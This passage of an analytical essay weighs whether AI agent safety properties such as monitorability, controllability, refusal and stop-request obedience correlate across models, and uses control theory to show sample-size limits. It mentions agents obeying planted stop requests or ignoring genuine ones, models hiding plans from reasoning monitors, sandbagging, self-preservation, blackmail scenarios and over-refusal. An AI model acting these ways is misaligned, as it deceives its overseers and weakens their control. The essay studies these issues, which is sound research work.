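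With L = 9, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9. A gust that would have moved the car 50 cm moves it only 5 cm, but a camera error of 10 cm moves it 9 cm. With L = 1/9, the gust moves the car 45 cm and the camera error moves it 1 cm. The controller receives only the sum of the real deviation and the camera error, so it can't correct one and ignore the other.

Engineers can ease this conflict because L, S and T vary with frequency. If gusts are slow and camera errors are fast, a controller can react strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones. The American engineer Hendrik Bode found that this also has a cost. If the loop is stable before the engineer closes it, remains stable afterwards and has at least two more poles than zeros (so that its response falls off quickly at high frequencies), then

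∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies ω from 0 to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so reducing them at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold at every frequency from 0 to 1 radian per second. This contributes −ln 10, or −2.30, to the integral. If the equipment can't react above 5 radians per second, the offsetting +2.30 has to come from frequencies between 1 and 5. If it is spread evenly, disturbances there become e^(2.30/4), or about 1.8, times as large as without feedback. A hundredfold reduction raises this factor to 3.2.

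The trade-off is worse for an unstable system. If the loop contains one mode that grows at rate 2, as x₂ does, the integral must equal 2π instead of 0. The tenfold reduction then requires amplification of about 8.6 times between 1 and 5 radians per second. Feedback can stabilise such a system, but the stabilised system may tolerate very little error.

Bode's integral applies to linear systems with fixed matrices, so it sets no limit on a language-model agent. S + T = 1 has a closer counterpart, because an agent may also be unable to tell a genuine signal from a false one. If it therefore obeys genuine and planted stop requests with the same probability p, it ignores a share 1 − p of the genuine ones and obeys a share p of the planted ones, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

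In Biyani and colleagues' tests without a signature check, the two error rates for each of the seven agents added up to between 23% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The sums are approximate because the genuine requests had six wordings and the planted ones only one. All are below 100%, which suggests that the agents could partly tell the requests apart. A signature check works like a better sensor. In principle it lets an agent obey more genuine requests without obeying more planted ones, but Biyani and colleagues didn't test planted requests with the check available.

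Chatbots show a similar conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A model scores higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models with higher scores on either of the first two tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. Many models therefore seem to differ mainly in how readily they refuse, and less in how well they recognise harm.

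A developer may be able to improve two properties even if they are negatively correlated across models. For example, GPT-5.1 showed both stability and control in Menon and colleagues' experiments on goal drift, because it kept its goal under pressure and adopted a new one when the operator changed it.

### Whether scores vary together across agents

Most studies of this question test too few agents. With 12 agents, a rank correlation must be above about 0.59 or below about -0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of that size will detect it only a little more than a third of the time.

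Van Deventer and colleagues compared monitorability with controllability in 12 models. They define controllability as how well a model follows instructions about its own written reasoning, which differs from an operator's ability to stop an agent. The concern is that a model with good control of its reasoning could hide its plans from a monitor, in which case the two scores should be negatively correlated. Three of the eight instructions asked the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence, three asked it to change the style, for example to capital letters, and two asked it to leave out a given word or the first person.

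The results depended on both the instruction and the monitorability test:

| Monitorability test | Six instructions to add or restyle | Leave out a word | Avoid the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the theorems used in physics problems | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Detect the influence of a hint | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

In a test on moral judgements, all eight correlations were positive. None of the negative correlations in the table reaches the 0.59 threshold. Six tests and eight instructions give 48 correlations, and two or three of them would be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Van Deventer and colleagues present the correlations as descriptive only.

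The physics scores also span only a narrow range, from 0.87 to 0.96. Their standard deviation across models is about 0.03, while the typical uncertainty of a single score is about 0.04. Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and may affect all models alike, but much of the ranking could still be due to chance.

The published scores also allow a check on whether different monitorability tests agree. OpenAI's suite has three kinds of test, represented here by the hint test, the physics test and one in which a model should admit that a chart is missing. The rank correlation is 0.39 between the hint and physics tests, 0.39 between the physics and missing-chart tests, and −0.16 between the hint and missing-chart tests. Even within one kind, the hint test and a sandbagging test have a correlation of −0.54, although the sandbagging scores are extremely noisy. Qwen3-32B's is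 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.42. These figures provide little support for a common trait, but they don't rule one out.

Controllability of reasoning doesn't look like a single property either. Scores on the six instructions to add something or change the style had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, but −0.29 with scores on the two instructions to leave something out. Scores can also change for trivial reasons. Qwen3-32B almost always starts its reasoning with "Okay". When the researchers banned "Okay" and "Alright" as first words, its average compliance rose from 8% to 25%. A correlation measured with a model's usual first words might therefore disappear with different ones.

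### Links through model size and accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Princeton's tracker of 15 agents, describes its four groups of metrics as "independent of raw capability". This is a claim about logical independence, meaning that a capable agent can be unreliable. The paper's measurements do show statistical links. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

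Size can therefore make robustness and safety scores rise together even if neither property affects the other. It can also make consistency look unrelated or opposed to robustness. Researchers have to compare agents of similar size or capability to find out whether two properties are linked for some other reason.

The formula for outcome consistency also ties it to accuracy. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy, consistency can take any value from 0 to 1, but the minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

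Faulty test questions can make two scores correlate even if the properties they measure are uncorrelated. If the answer key is wrong, for example, an agent that confidently gives the right answer loses marks for both accuracy and calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, predictability and safety scores improved for almost all agents.

### How far safety scores track capability

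General capability is the most obvious common cause of good scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a single capability component that explained about 70% of models' performance across benchmarks, and found that many were highly correlated with it. The paper adds that a low correlation doesn't necessarily make a benchmark good. A test that returned random numbers, for instance, would also be uncorrelated with capability.

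*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including resistance to adversarial prompts and acceptance of correction. One common factor explained 60% of the variation, and models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Among the 19 models scored on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Capability thus accounts for about half of the variation in the factor among these models.

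The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. If capability affects behaviours only through the common factor, holding capability constant would reduce this to about 0.36. Some of the remaining correlation may arise because developers work on all kinds of safety together, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. The scoring may also contribute, because one model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every behaviour. If it tended to score a model's answers too high or too low overall, all 37 scores would move together.

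Self-preservation was the one exception to the pattern, with a loading (its correlation with the factor) of −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may conflict with general alignment, but with 24 models a loading this small can't be distinguished from zero.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a more divided structure. They used item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams. In this method, the probability that a model gives the safe answer to question j is

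1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers estimated θ separately for each benchmark and then looked for common factors among 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, while strictness and contextual harm had one of 0.65.

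This result may differ from Petrova and Burden's because the studies used different tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that penalises excessive refusal, so a model couldn't do well on everything just by being cautious. They also tested many more models and used several scoring methods. But the number of factors still depends on the statistical method, since a variant of their analysis supported only two. Neither study measured observability, controllability, stability and robustness together, so neither can show how the four are related.

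Small samples can suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. *Safety, or Just Capability?* measured how often models recognise harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless and how well they avoid completing harmful tasks. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that improving one would harm the other, but it was +0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

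The correlation with capability was just as unstable. The correlation between recognising harmless records and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The correlation between MMLU scores and balanced accuracy, which also counts how well a model recognises unsafe records, was 0.71. So two ways of scoring the same answers can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a test merely measures capability.

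Capability can also improve one outcome and worsen another. In the same study, scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models.

### What an adequate test needs

To find out whether the four properties are independent in practice, researchers would have to measure all of them on the same agents and the same tasks. They would also need many agents. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation. Four properties make six pairs, so the last column uses a stricter significance level, 5% divided by six:

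| True correlation | Agents needed to test one pair | Agents needed to test six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 129 |

These numbers are for unrelated agents, so a sample with many models from one developer would have to be larger. Rank correlations also need slightly more agents.

The researchers would then hold capability constant. If two scores x and y have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of p and q with capability, the correlation that remains is

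(r − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

Here r is the correlation between two property scores, and p and q are their correlations with capability. If r = 0.5 and p = q = 0.7, adjusting for capability reduces the correlation between the properties to 0.02. The adjustment can also reveal a correlation. If r = 0, p = 0.60 and q = −0.44, the adjusted correlation is 0.37. The capability score should come from separate tasks, since otherwise a lucky run or a faulty answer key could affect both it and the property scores.

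The scores must also contain little noise. If half the variation in each of two scores is random error, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. A low correlation is therefore good evidence of independence only if repeated measurements of each property agree closely. Using different runs and different judges for each property would help keep their errors separate.

Even a large study of this kind couldn't show whether improving one property harms another. To find out, researchers would have to make one change to an agent, such as adding a signature check, and measure all four properties before and after.

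### Why the scores cannot simply be added

Adding positively correlated scores counts the information they share more than once. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so a total that includes both gives nearly double weight to strict refusal. If scores are negatively correlated, adding them hides differences between models, and a model that refuses almost everything can look as safe as one that refuses almost nothing. If two scores have equal spread and a correlation of −0.7, their average varies only about 39% as much as either score.

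Properties may also be useful only in combination. In the two-state system, setting B = (1, 1) lets an engineer push x₂, but the output doesn't show which way to push. Setting C = (1, 1) lets the engineer watch x₂ grow without being able to stop it. A feedback controller can stabilise the system only after both changes, but a total score would rise after either one.

The same problem arises when an operator relies on a monitor to detect dangerous acts and on the agent to obey a stop request. Suppose the monitor detects half of the dangerous acts in time, and the agent would obey a stop request for half of them. If detection and obedience are independent, the operator prevents 25% of the acts. If the agent would obey for exactly the acts that the monitor detects, the operator prevents 50%, and if the agent would obey only for the acts that the monitor misses, the operator prevents none. Both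 scores are 0.5 in all three scenarios, so to tell them apart, a tester has to run the whole sequence and count how often the monitor raises an alarm and the agent then stops.
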